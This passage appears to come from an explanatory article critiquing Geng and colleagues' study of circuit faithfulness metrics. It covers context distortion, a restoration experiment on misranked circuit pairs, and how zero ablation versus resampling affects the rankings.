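Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion. A circuit's nodes normally receive signals from the whole model, but a faithfulness test replaces many of those signals. The replacements can disrupt one circuit less than another, but the less disrupted circuit doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits, half from the pretrained models and half from InterpBench. In every pair, W had lost at least half a point but had the better faithfulness score on both the validation prompts and the other prompts. They then restored the full model's original signals on some edges outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged.

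They grouped these edges by the node that receives them. For each pair, they tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if it made faithfulness rank B higher on both sets of prompts. At least one selection succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. At the smallest size, selections succeeded for 60 pairs, typically by restoring 17 edges into a single node.

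These results show that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. Because Geng and colleagues selected the cases and allowed up to 50 attempts for each, the results don't show that context distortion causes 96% of all misrankings. When two circuits have similar scores, many changes could reverse their order. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking.

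The restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would not have computed. Geng and colleagues therefore use restoration to diagnose the problem, not as a better faithfulness score. A test that restored most of the model's signals would no longer measure what the circuit can do on its own.

### Held-out behaviour under resampling

A more basic limitation is that Geng and colleagues measured Q, how well a circuit behaves, under resampling. A circuit can't process a prompt by itself, so they had to assign replacement values to the edges outside it. Q therefore also depends on those values.

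The ranking of the two earlier circuits, one with only edge A and one with only edge B, depends on the values given to edges outside the circuit. With corrupted values, B alone matches the full model and A alone recovers nothing, so a behaviour test that uses those values ranks B higher. With zeros, A has the higher faithfulness (0.56 compared with 0.44), so a faithfulness test with zero ablation misranks the pair relative to that behaviour test. If the behaviour test had used zeros, A would count as the better circuit, and a faithfulness test with corrupted values would misrank them.

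The rise from 18.0% to 41.2% therefore partly measures how much zero ablation differs from resampling. It doesn't prove that zero ablation is worse at identifying the model's mechanism. Measuring behaviour separately under zero ablation and resampling would show how much of the rise remains when the two tests match.

The 18.0% figure avoids this problem because both tests used resampling. It reflects differences between the two scores and between the two sets of prompts. KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, while Q usually depends only on the chosen answer. A small change in the probabilities can alter that answer when two options are close, but a larger change elsewhere may not.

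For the restoration results, the researchers changed only the signals in the faithfulness test and kept the original ranking of the circuits by Q, which they had measured with resampled signals. The change reversed the faithfulness ranking so that the two tests agreed, but this didn't independently establish that B was closer to the model's own computation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the full model's answers under resampling without using the same mechanism.
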